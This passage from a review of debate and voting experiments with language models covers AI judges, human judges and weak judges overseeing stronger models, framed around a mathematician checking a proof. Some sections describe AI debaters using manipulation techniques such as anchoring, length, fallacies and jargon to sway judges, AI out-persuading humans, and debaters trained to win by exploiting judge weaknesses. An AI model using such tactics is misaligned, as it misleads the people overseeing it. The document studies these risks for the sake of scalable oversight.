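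| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Solitary revision scored higher than debate in all six rows, although the two Llama differences could be due to chance. In the first row, debate more than doubled the accuracy of a single answer, but the copies that never saw a peer's answer improved even more, so comparing debate only with a single answer would overstate its benefit.

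On GSM-Hard, copies of Qwen2.5-7B did better after reading solutions to unrelated problems than after reading their peers' solutions to the problem they were working on. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that the unrelated solutions may have contained useful patterns of calculation. Even so, the peers' solutions should have helped more if the copies had been checking them.

Debate also used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as solitary revision. For two of the three models, the copies wrote about as much or less in the debate, and nearly all the extra tokens came from reading. A single copy with ten times the usual allowance for checking its own work did about as well as the full debate or better, again using a fraction of the tokens.

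To save space, Bertalanič and Fortuna cut each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens, roughly a hundred words. An arithmetic slip may fit within that limit, but a careful objection to a lemma usually won't. The experiment is good evidence against circulating short summaries among copies of one small model, but much weaker evidence against letting different expert-level systems read each other's full arguments.

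### How a panel loses a correct answer

Suppose the disputed proof is flawed, but the two dissenters change their verdict to "valid" because the other five confidently approved it. The final vote is 7–0, and the mathematician never hears about the lemma.

In this case the debate reaches the same verdict as a plain vote, but it hides the split that would have warned the mathematician to trust the verdict less. In the running example with independent errors, where each of seven systems is right 80% of the time, seven matching answers are right 99.99% of the time. If every split panel instead debates until all seven systems adopt the opening majority's answer, a unanimous verdict is right only 96.7% of the time, because some of the unanimous panels began at 4–3. The mathematician cannot tell which panels those were unless she kept the opening votes.

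Bertalanič and Fortuna's panels did become more uniform. On MMLU-Hard, an average of 90.1% of the Qwen copies agreed with their panel's most popular answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after solitary revision, even though the debating panels were right less often. Copies adopted the previous round's most popular answer 85.5% of the time, and still did so 77.2% of the time when each read two peers instead of nine. These rates probably overstate conformity, because they count copies that were convinced by a good argument as well as copies that merely gave in. But good arguments less easily explain why debate produced more agreement and lower accuracy than solitary revision.

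The same experiment measured how often a copy abandoned a correct answer after reading its peers, and how often it repaired a wrong one:

| | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 6.9% | 18.8% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 10.9% | 8.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.9% | 18.9% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 14.8% | 17.7% |
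| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 15.8% |

A repair rate above the abandonment rate does not guarantee a net gain, because the two percentages apply to different numbers of answers. At Qwen2.5-7B's single-answer accuracy on the MMLU-Hard questions, 573 of 1,000 answers would be right and 427 wrong. After reading its peers' answers, the model would abandon about 74 correct answers and repair about 81 wrong ones, a net gain of seven. The same rough calculation gives Ministral a gain of two or three and Llama a loss of 13. On these questions, the exchange changed many answers but barely improved accuracy, as the counting model of Choi and colleagues predicts.

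Hu and colleagues found similar turnover when they compared debate with voting. With Llama on MuSiQue, the vote was right on 121 of 300 questions. Debate got 37 of those wrong and corrected 47 of the other 179. With Ministral, debate got 33 of the vote's correct answers wrong and corrected 27 of its wrong ones. Seventeen of Llama's 47 corrections came on the 61 questions where all three voters had agreed on a wrong answer, which no vote could have corrected. But debate also overturned 18 of the 66 unanimous answers that were right.

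### Conformity is only part of the trouble

On Choi and colleagues' arithmetic questions, the opening majority was right 99% of the time, but accuracy fell to 67% after debate. Some copies must have abandoned a correct majority rather than simply following it. When Choi and colleagues changed the rules so that each copy adopted the majority's answer with a probability of 30%, accuracy after five rounds was 90% instead of 67%. Averaged over all seven benchmarks, though, the best version of this rule scored 76.3%, slightly less than majority voting.

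Ministral failed in a similar way on GSM-Hard. Its copies abandoned 70% of their correct answers and agreed with each other less after debate than after revising alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to the longer prompt, which seems to have disrupted the model's calculations regardless of what the peers had written.

Models may also change their answers without good reason. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, three copies of a model had to name the feeling of somebody having fun. Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". After reading the other answers, all three switched, so the majority changed from pleasure to laughter even though none of them had produced a new argument.

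Kaesberg and colleagues tested two ways of limiting what copies of Llama 3 8B share with each other on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of inference. When the copies passed on only their reasoning and hid their answers, accuracy fell from 58.3% to 51.9%. When each copy drafted its own answer and then saw only the other solutions from the previous round, with no back-and-forth discussion, accuracy rose to 65.7%.

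They also asked copies whether they wanted to challenge the panel's final answer. On StrategyQA, copies challenged it 60% less often when they were given the discussion that had led to it. A transcript of agreement can apparently make a later reader less critical. Before any debate, the mathematician should therefore show the objection to a fresh system without the approvals.

### Panels of different models

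Most of these experiments used copies of one model, which is the least favorable case for debate. Copies have the same knowledge, so debate gives each one little new information. Zhang and colleagues mixed models by picking GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B at random for each debater's turn. With Du and colleagues' method, the mixed panels averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% for panels of GPT-4o-mini alone and 69.9% for panels of Llama alone.

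The mixed panel therefore outperformed both single-model panels, which the votes among different models in the previous section usually failed to do. Much of the gain came from questions that only one of the two single-model panels could answer. On those questions, panel members with the right answer had evidently persuaded the others, or at least outvoted them.

Zhang and colleagues did not test which of the two it was. They report no vote among the mixed models without a debate, but they do report a vote among repeated step-by-step answers from GPT-4o-mini on the seven benchmarks that don't involve programming. That vote averaged 80.4%, and the best mixed debate averaged 80.0% on the same seven. A user with access to both models would have done equally well by asking the better one several times and taking a vote. The result still suggests that mixed panels deserve more attention than panels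 of copies, and that future tests should include a mixed vote.

### Choosing what the debaters read

To counter shared misconceptions, Estornell and Liu removed near-duplicate answers before each round. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method in *Hear Both Sides*. After each round, another language model selects the messages that differ most from each other and from the majority's answer. The debaters read only those messages, in their original wording, along with the result of the last vote and a score for how uncertain each message's sender was.

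| Average over six benchmarks | Ordinary debate | Majority vote | Debate with selected messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.9% | 49.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.3% | 61.4% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 72.2% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.9% | 68.5% | 71.1% |

This is the best evidence for cooperative debate in these experiments. The method beat the vote with all four models, by 1 to 6 points. Adding only the vote result or only the uncertainty scores to an ordinary debate worked less well than the full method each time, so the selection of messages probably contributed to the gain.

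The smallest model gained the most, and it is also the one most likely to benefit from rechecking its own work. Nguyen and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a panel whose models revise their answers alone, and revising alone beat ordinary debate in every row of Bertalanič and Fortuna's table. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the advantage over voting comes from the dissenting messages.

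The two lower rows also show how much the results depend on the details of an experiment. Choi and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on the same six benchmarks plus one more, and the vote beat an ordinary two-round debate by more than three points. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, debate was ahead by a fraction of a point. A difference of two or three points in a single study is not enough reason to choose one procedure over the other.

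### Which decision rule suits which question

After a debate, the panel still has to settle on an answer. Kaesberg and colleagues compared two ways of doing so. Three copies of Llama 3 with different expert roles discussed each question, then either voted on the solutions or kept discussing until enough of them agreed with one proposal (consensus). The models discussed the question in both cases, so the experiment doesn't test whether discussion is worthwhile.

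Kaesberg and colleagues found that voting was 13.2% better than consensus on reasoning tasks, while consensus was 2.8% better on knowledge tasks. They suggest that voting preserves several lines of reasoning, while consensus makes the copies of the model check a factual claim repeatedly. The reasoning result is weak evidence for a general rule, because it depends almost entirely on two of the three benchmarks. On one of those two, a set of murder mysteries, the 8B model had failed to follow the instructions under the consensus rule.

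Llama 3 70B followed them, and voting's 26-point advantage on the murder mysteries became a deficit of about one point. Voting kept a large lead only on a reading test that includes questions the text cannot answer (69.9 against 56.4). In the 8B experiments, consensus had done better on those unanswerable questions and worse on the rest. On the three knowledge tests, the 70B model's scores under the two rules differed by less than three points, and voting scored higher on one test. So which rule works better seems to depend on the model and the particular test at least as much as on whether a question needs knowledge or reasoning.

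Longer discussions did not help either. On StrategyQA, accuracy tended to fall slightly as the number of rounds increased from one to ten. It tended to rise slightly with more copies. For a panel of small models, a fixed budget is probably better used on more opening answers than on more rounds.

### From small models to experts

The largest models in these experiments were Llama 3 and 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and most of the others had 14 billion parameters or fewer. All are much weaker than the systems the mathematician would ask. The results with Llama 3 70B suggest that discussion becomes less useful as models improve, since panels of that model that voted after a discussion beat a single step-by-step answer on only two of six benchmarks. But an 8B model that abandons a correct sum after reading nine others may just be bad at checking arguments, and a stronger system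 could be much better at it.

The results depend on the questions as much as on the models. Zhang and colleagues observe that most benchmark questions need only a single piece of knowledge. A system either has that knowledge or doesn't, so its peers can add little except another vote. They would have much more to discuss in a twenty-page proof.

The mathematician could test this on the old proofs with known flaws that she collected to look for shared errors. She would have the seven systems judge each proof once and record the vote. Then she would run the panel twice more, starting from those same verdicts. In one run, each system would reread the proof alone, and in the other, the systems would read each other's full objections. If exchanging objections does not catch more flaws than rereading, or if it makes the panel reject many more sound proofs, she can skip the debate.

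## Experiments with human judges who know less than the debaters

If the seven systems cannot usefully persuade each other, the mathematician can have two of them argue opposing sides to her. Whether she would rule correctly depends on how well people judge arguments about things they don't understand, which researchers have tested on more than a thousand people.

In the usual experiment, each judge sees a question with two possible answers and records a first guess. Some judges then read a debate, while others hear from a single consultant, who may be defending the wrong answer. All the judges then choose again, and the experimenters compare their choices with the correct answers. Random guessing would score 50% on average.

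### A passage the judge cannot see

In the early experiments, the debaters could read a long passage, and the judge had to answer a comprehension question about it without reading it in full. Carro and colleagues summarize the results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that neither one-turn nor two-turn debates made judges more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had language models debate, which substantially helped the human judges. More persuasive debaters also led to more accurate verdicts.

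Skill had the opposite effect when judges heard from only one consultant. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments agreed more often with stronger consultants and so were right less often.

A hidden passage makes the honest debater's job unusually easy, though. In some of these experiments the debaters could quote the passage, and the judge knew that the quotes were genuine. If the question is why a ship's captain turned back, showing the judge one line from his log may settle it. The mathematician already has all twenty pages of the proof but lacks the expertise to assess them quickly, which a quotation can't give her.

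### Claims about new technology

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false in each, about ten technologies that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. They did not hide a text from the judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of at most 100 words for each. The 507 judges came from an online recruitment platform and had agreed not to look anything up.

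One pair of statements is about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement is that the government banned them, which held back an existing market. The false one is that it funded exploratory research and then gave up because the idea was not viable. In the debate, the honest side cites Concorde, which entered service in 1976. The other side replies that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. Judges who have heard of Concorde can decide at once, but the others must choose between two confident accounts.

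| | Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question about a related claim | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The 16-point gain after debate is statistically significant but probably overstates the benefit, because the 92 judges started well below 50% and even random second answers would have raised their score. Their final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance, since 92 random guesses would score at least that high about one time in eleven.

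Two more groups read the same kind of debate and then discussed it with others. Their answers from before the discussion give a steadier estimate. Across all 324 judges, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. A ten-point gain in a group that large is unlikely to be luck, but the judges were still wrong about four times in ten.

These averages also depend on what the judges already believed. Before the debate, each judge had said whether they believed a general claim about the technology, for example that supersonic aircraft exist, and about half of them believed the false version. That split was mostly natural, but where one group was larger, Carro and colleagues dropped some of its responses at random. In the debate condition, judges who started with the true general belief went from 61.7% to 70.2% correct, and those who started with the false one went from 20.0% to 44.4%. The second group's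 improvement was the largest in the experiment, but its judges were still wrong more often than right.

The debater on the false side also had to defend the false general belief throughout, a rule meant to stop the two debaters from agreeing in different words. Bigger lies may be easier to catch, and denying that supersonic aircraft exist is a bigger lie than glossing over a gap in a lemma.

After hearing a consultant, judges became more confident (from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale) but no more accurate, so their confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. After a debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and gave some indication of accuracy. Judges who reported a confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of judges were that confident.

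### An opponent mainly protects judges who were right

People might resist correction more on subjects they have argued about for years. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 121 claims about COVID-19. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics, and each judged several claims. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. It could cite reference documents, and the judges could ask it questions.

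Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The difference was clear mainly among judges with mainstream views, who ended at 71.1% after debates and 55.9% after consultancies. The sceptics ended at 69.0% and 64.3%, a gap that could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues also used claims about climate change, but only with AI judges, so it isn't known whether the human results extend to that subject.

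In both experiments, the published figures allow a closer look at who changed their minds:

| | Wrong at first, right at the end | Right at first, wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% |

The first column gives the share of initially wrong answers that the judges corrected, and the second gives the share of initially right answers that they abandoned. A lone consultant led to about as many corrections as a debate, although it argued for the truth only half the time. The advantage of debate was almost entirely that judges abandoned fewer right answers. They often did so after hearing only a consultant, but far less often when an opponent responded.

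So an opponent seems to protect a judge from error more than it adds to her knowledge. If the mathematician already leans towards the right verdict on the proof, she will probably still do so after a debate, but if she leans the wrong way, she has a less than even chance of changing her mind, judging by these results.

The judge's confidence afterwards would also need discounting. Rahman and colleagues scored judges' stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after reading a debate, and worse after hearing a consultant.

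### A consultant who is usually right

Rahman and colleagues' figures also make it possible to estimate how judges would do with a consultant who is right more than half the time. Judges ended up right in 84% of the sessions in which the consultant argued for the truth, and in 37% of those in which it didn't. If a consultant is right with probability a, and judges respond to it in the same way, their accuracy is

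$$0.84\,a+0.37\,(1-a)$$

Judges would match debate's 70% accuracy if their consultant were right about 70% of the time, and would exceed it if the consultant were right more often. If the consultant were right 75% of the time, a user who simply believed it would also be right 75% of the time, which is better than judges would do with that consultant or did with debate.

Recchia and colleagues tested judges with a consultant of that quality. In their first study, 192 people answered one question each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They could chat freely with GPT-3.5, a very old model by now. When asked directly, the model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly, and the participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers, which amounts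 to a one-round debate.

Participants who read no such arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly below the 75% they would have reached by accepting the model's answers. Those who read both arguments were right 73% of the time. The difference between the two groups was not significant overall, but readers of both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues found that last result in an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation. It fits the idea that an opposing argument protects people from a mistaken adviser but helps little when the adviser is seldom mistaken.

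The second study gave people far more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, showed each of them GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, and asked them to research each question online for about twenty minutes. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to research, written by the same model. Their final answers were right 73% of the time, and those of the other half 74%. After some 1,700 hours of checking, if everyone used the suggested time, the freelancers were no more accurate than if they had trusted the model. The checking also made them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

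An earlier experiment with more encouraging results had found that people working with a model did better than either the model alone or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed its data and concluded that some participants had probably known things the model did not. These participants could answer questions about those things themselves and defer to the model on the rest. This strategy is sensible, but it becomes less useful as systems learn more, and it helps little when a system knows more than the user about everything relevant.

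However, deferring works only if there is one system to defer to and the user knows roughly how often it is right. The mathematician has seven systems that disagree. If one of them had a clearly better record on similar proofs, this evidence would favor trusting that system over holding a debate and judging it herself.

### Human juries

Several judges might do better than one. Using answers they had already collected, Carro and colleagues grouped 216 of their judges into 72 juries of three whose members had read the same debate but never met. The majority was right in 62.5% of juries. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised this to 65.3%, the best result in the human half of the study.

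The weighting produces only two more correct juries, 47 instead of 45. The benefit of voting is also unsurprising. By Condorcet's formula, the majority of three independent judges is right 63% of the time if each judge is right 59% of the time.

The make-up of the jury mattered much more than the voting rule. The weighted vote was right 86% of the time when most members had started with the true general belief, but only 44% of the time when most had started with the false one. If the mathematician wants a jury for the disputed lemma, she should therefore focus more on choosing jurors who understand the surrounding subject than on how to count their votes.

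Discussion among the jurors did not improve their accuracy. In another condition, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small online groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Carro and colleagues also had 105 people chat with two AI systems, each arguing for one of the two statements. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance, and confidence rose again.

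Ten minutes is short, and strangers discussing unfamiliar technology have little to tell each other. Specialists with a week to talk might gain more. But a jury that becomes more confident without becoming more accurate is worse than one that never talked, because its confidence misleads whoever relies on it. Jurors should at least write down their verdicts before they talk to each other.

### AI systems as jurors

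In the other half of their study, Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. These judges started from a much better position than the people, because the facts were probably in their training data:

| AI judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
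| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. For two of the three small models, much of the harm came from the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side's argument came first in the transcript and 42.4% when it came second. The two debaters had written their arguments at the same time, so the order gave no evidence about who was right.

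To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues also told half of the AI judges to hold the false general belief. With debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, although that change could be chance, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the judge to answer from the assigned perspective but also to abandon it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its mistaken belief may have been following the first of these instructions.

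The panels of AI judges used the same assigned beliefs. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after the debate, the panel's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Nearly all of the drop occurred in panels where two of the three copies had started with the true belief. Accuracy in those panels fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. But Carro and colleagues counted panels that failed to agree as wrong, and these 4.1% of panels could account for up to four of the five points lost. In practice, a panel that can't agree is much less dangerous than one that agrees on a false answer, because the user knows to look further.

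The copies also gave in to each other. Without a consensus rule, judges in the minority changed their answers about three times as often as judges in the majority (25.1% against 8.2%). Minority judges who were right abandoned their answer somewhat more often than those who were wrong corrected theirs. In panels of seven copies, discussion lowered the average judge's accuracy slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%.

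Mixed panels did better. Carro and colleagues drew seven judges from five different models and gave each an invented personal background. Discussion raised the average judge's accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority now adopted a correct answer more often than they abandoned one. This is one of the few clear benefits of discussion in the experiments so far, but its cause is uncertain because the models and the invented backgrounds changed together. The average judge's accuracy can also rise without changing the panel's majority verdict, if a minority joins a majority that is already right. Carro and colleagues did not test a plain vote in mixed panels, which would have shown how much the discussion itself contributed.

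### Persuasion without better evidence

In all these experiments the debaters tried to win, but nobody had told them to exploit particular weaknesses in human judgment. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, did exactly that. They took four detective stories with known culprits and had one AI debater accuse the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative technique:

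- repeating an early piece of information so that it dominates the rest (anchoring)
- speaking at greater length
- using logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two options
- dressing up ordinary points in technical language.

Each of 369 people judged one debate without having read the story. On average, a technique moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points to 11.1 for greater length, but none was statistically significant on its own. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so some judges may have responded to that rather than the length.

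Liu and colleagues screened the debates beforehand. Six AI models judged each one, and a manipulated debate stayed in the experiment only if it moved at least one model towards the manipulating side and none away from it. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of manipulation that had already worked on at least one AI model, and unscreened manipulation would probably have less effect. But training a debater to win would involve much the same selection, so the screened figure may be more relevant to debaters trained that way.

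Either side could use the techniques, and they helped the truthful side as well as the false one. The effects might cancel out if both sides used them equally well, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. Recognizing the manipulation may also offer some protection. The 88 participants who correctly named the manipulating side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% among the others. But the experimenters asked about manipulation only after the verdict, so some participants may have called a side manipulative because they had already rejected it.

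Speaking order appeared to matter even more than manipulation. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the speaking order was fixed for each story, and the truthful side spoke first in only two of the four, so the gap could also have arisen because those two stories were easier. Presenting each debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

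A more general worry is that AI systems are becoming more persuasive than any human the judge has encountered. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. Each persuader chatted with members of the public about a political question. The debaters raised people's agreement with the assigned position by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral conversation, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap.

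The AI's advantage over the human debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write messages of human length at human speed. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The advantage seems to come from presenting more information than a person can produce in the same time.

These conversations had no opponent and no correct answer, so they show how far one persuader can move somebody, not how well people judge a debate. They are most relevant to consultancy, where nobody answers the persuader's many claims. In a debate the other side can make just as many, but a judge who can check only a few may be no better off. A word limit is a simple defense, and Carro and colleagues' limit of 100 words per turn already serves as one. It also has a drawback for the mathematician, because a sound objection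 to a lemma may not fit into 100 words.

### What one verdict is worth

Two independent groups of researchers, using modern AI systems and human judges, found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a lone advocate who might be lying. But with debate, the judges were right only about 59% of the time in one experiment and 70% in the other. If a judge is right 70% of the time on valid and flawed proofs alike, the judge is about 2.3 times (70/30) as likely to call a valid proof valid as to call a flawed one valid. At 59%, the ratio is only 1.4.

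In the earlier example, where accepting a flawed proof was ten times as bad as rejecting a valid one, the mathematician needed a ratio of at least 10. The 5–2 vote of her correlated systems gave her 2.5. Suppose she now holds a debate, judges it as well as Rahman and colleagues' participants did, and concludes that the proof is valid. If her errors were independent of the systems' errors, she could multiply the two ratios and get 5.8, still below 10. But her errors are unlikely to be independent, since everything she heard in the debate came from two of the same systems.

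She may well be a better judge than the laypeople in these experiments, because she can test a single disputed line herself, while they had to weigh claims they couldn't check. To accept the proof on her verdict alone, she would have to be correct about 91% of the time.

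## Experiments with AI judges weaker than the systems they judge

Experiments with human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers have a weaker language model judge stronger ones. The weaker model stands in for a person who knows less than the debaters, and it is cheap enough to decide thousands of cases. Developers may also want to use such a judge in practice, for instance by having last year's model check the answers of this year's.

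An AI judge is an imperfect substitute for a human one. It was usually trained on much the same text as the debaters, which may help it follow their arguments but may also give it the same blind spots. It also has to be weaker than the debaters on the specific questions being debated. Most of Carro and colleagues' AI judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so the debate could add little.

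The judge decides alone, after a consultancy, or after a debate. The comparison between debate and judging alone matters most to a user, because a debate is wasted effort if the judge does at least as well without it.

### Debate against judging alone

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared all three conditions on nine sets of two-answer questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, the older Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small Gemma 7B. Across the tasks, judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy in which the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time.

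Whether debate also beat judging alone depended on why the judge was weaker. For some questions, only the debaters could read an article that contained the answer. Debate helped every judge except Gemma on these questions, but giving the judge the article worked better. On questions about general knowledge, science, mathematics and logic, the judge had the same information as the debaters and was weaker only in ability. On these, GPT-3.5 did better after a debate than alone (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

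A modest gain for one judge out of four is weak support for debate, and these questions most resemble the mathematician's, since she has the whole proof in front of her. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges did poorly in part because developers train models to answer questions directly rather than to assess arguments. Three rounds of debate were no better than one.

Kenton and colleagues also tested the consultant when it defended the answer it would have given itself, which was right 84% of the time on these questions. The judges tended to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, they rejected many more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones. The weaker judges were less accurate overall with an opponent than with the consultant alone. Hearing both sides could still be preferable for someone who loses ten times as much by accepting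 a flawed proof as by rejecting a valid one.

### A critic that is free to agree

In most debates, one side has to defend a falsehood. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) drops this requirement. One copy of a strong model proposes a solution, another copy acts as critic and either agrees or objects, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The judge is in much the same position as a mathematician who has a complete proof and someone else's objection to it.

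The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of colored grids. A follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added competition mathematics. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 score for recognizing correct solutions and the F1 score for recognizing incorrect ones. An F1 score combines precision and recall. A judge that accepts every solution when 60% are correct is right 60% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.375.

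| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
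| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges that accept and reject about equally often, which could make debate look better than it is. Elasky and colleagues then also published plain accuracy. By that measure, debate still clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points.

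Judging from the solution alone is a stricter baseline for debate than consultancy is. In mathematics, all three judges did worse after listening to a consultant than after only reading the solution, because the consultant talked them into agreeing. Much of debate's lead over consultancy in mathematics therefore comes from consultancy making the judges worse. Compared with reading the solution alone, debate in mathematics gained five points with the strongest pair, made no difference with gpt-oss, and lost five points with the weakest pair. Debate's large gains, between 15 and 19 points, were on the puzzles and on the larger Qwen model's programs.

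Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. For the three pairs that gained in the original experiments, the judge's rate of approving wrong solutions was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than in consultancy, while its rate of rejecting correct ones hardly changed. The critics' mistakes were also mostly approvals of wrong solutions rather than invented flaws. So when a critic has nothing to gain from objecting, an objection deserves more weight than an approval, which is a reason to take the two dissenters seriously.

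### The critic has to be better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues compared the pairs that gained with those that did not. Pairs gained only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In every pair, the critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone was not enough. In the two programming pairs that failed, the critic and judge were about equally good at checking, so the judge had nothing to learn from the critic.

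The judge also had to check what the critic wrote. In the successful pairs, judges worked through the problem themselves in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% after reading a critique, when it mostly summarized what each side had said. These patterns come from only five pairs, and the pairs that gained also had the most capable models, so general ability may explain part of the difference.

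Even in the successful pairs, the judges ended up within three points of the critic's own score, so a user who simply believed the critic would have done about as well. A judge is useful if it catches the critic's errors, and these judges often didn't. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it recognized correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must come from harder questions, since those are the ones critics get wrong. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge was probably mostly rubber-stamping the critic's opinion.

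The judge and critic always came from the same model family, which may make this worse. Before relying on an AI judge, the mathematician could use her old proofs with known flaws to test whether the critic finds more of the flaws than the judge does alone. She could also test whether the judge still accepts a sound proof when given a bad objection.

### What changes when systems train to win

In the experiments so far, models were prompted to argue, and the judge's verdict did not affect how they behaved afterwards. When the verdict is used as a training reward, a system can learn to win routinely by exploiting a weakness in the judge, even one that rarely shows.

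Irving and colleagues proposed debate with weaker judges in mind, but early attempts were limited. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on reading-comprehension questions about passages the judge could not see, and assigned them the wrong answer to defend half the time. They reported that judges became more accurate, whereas an earlier project had found no significant gain.

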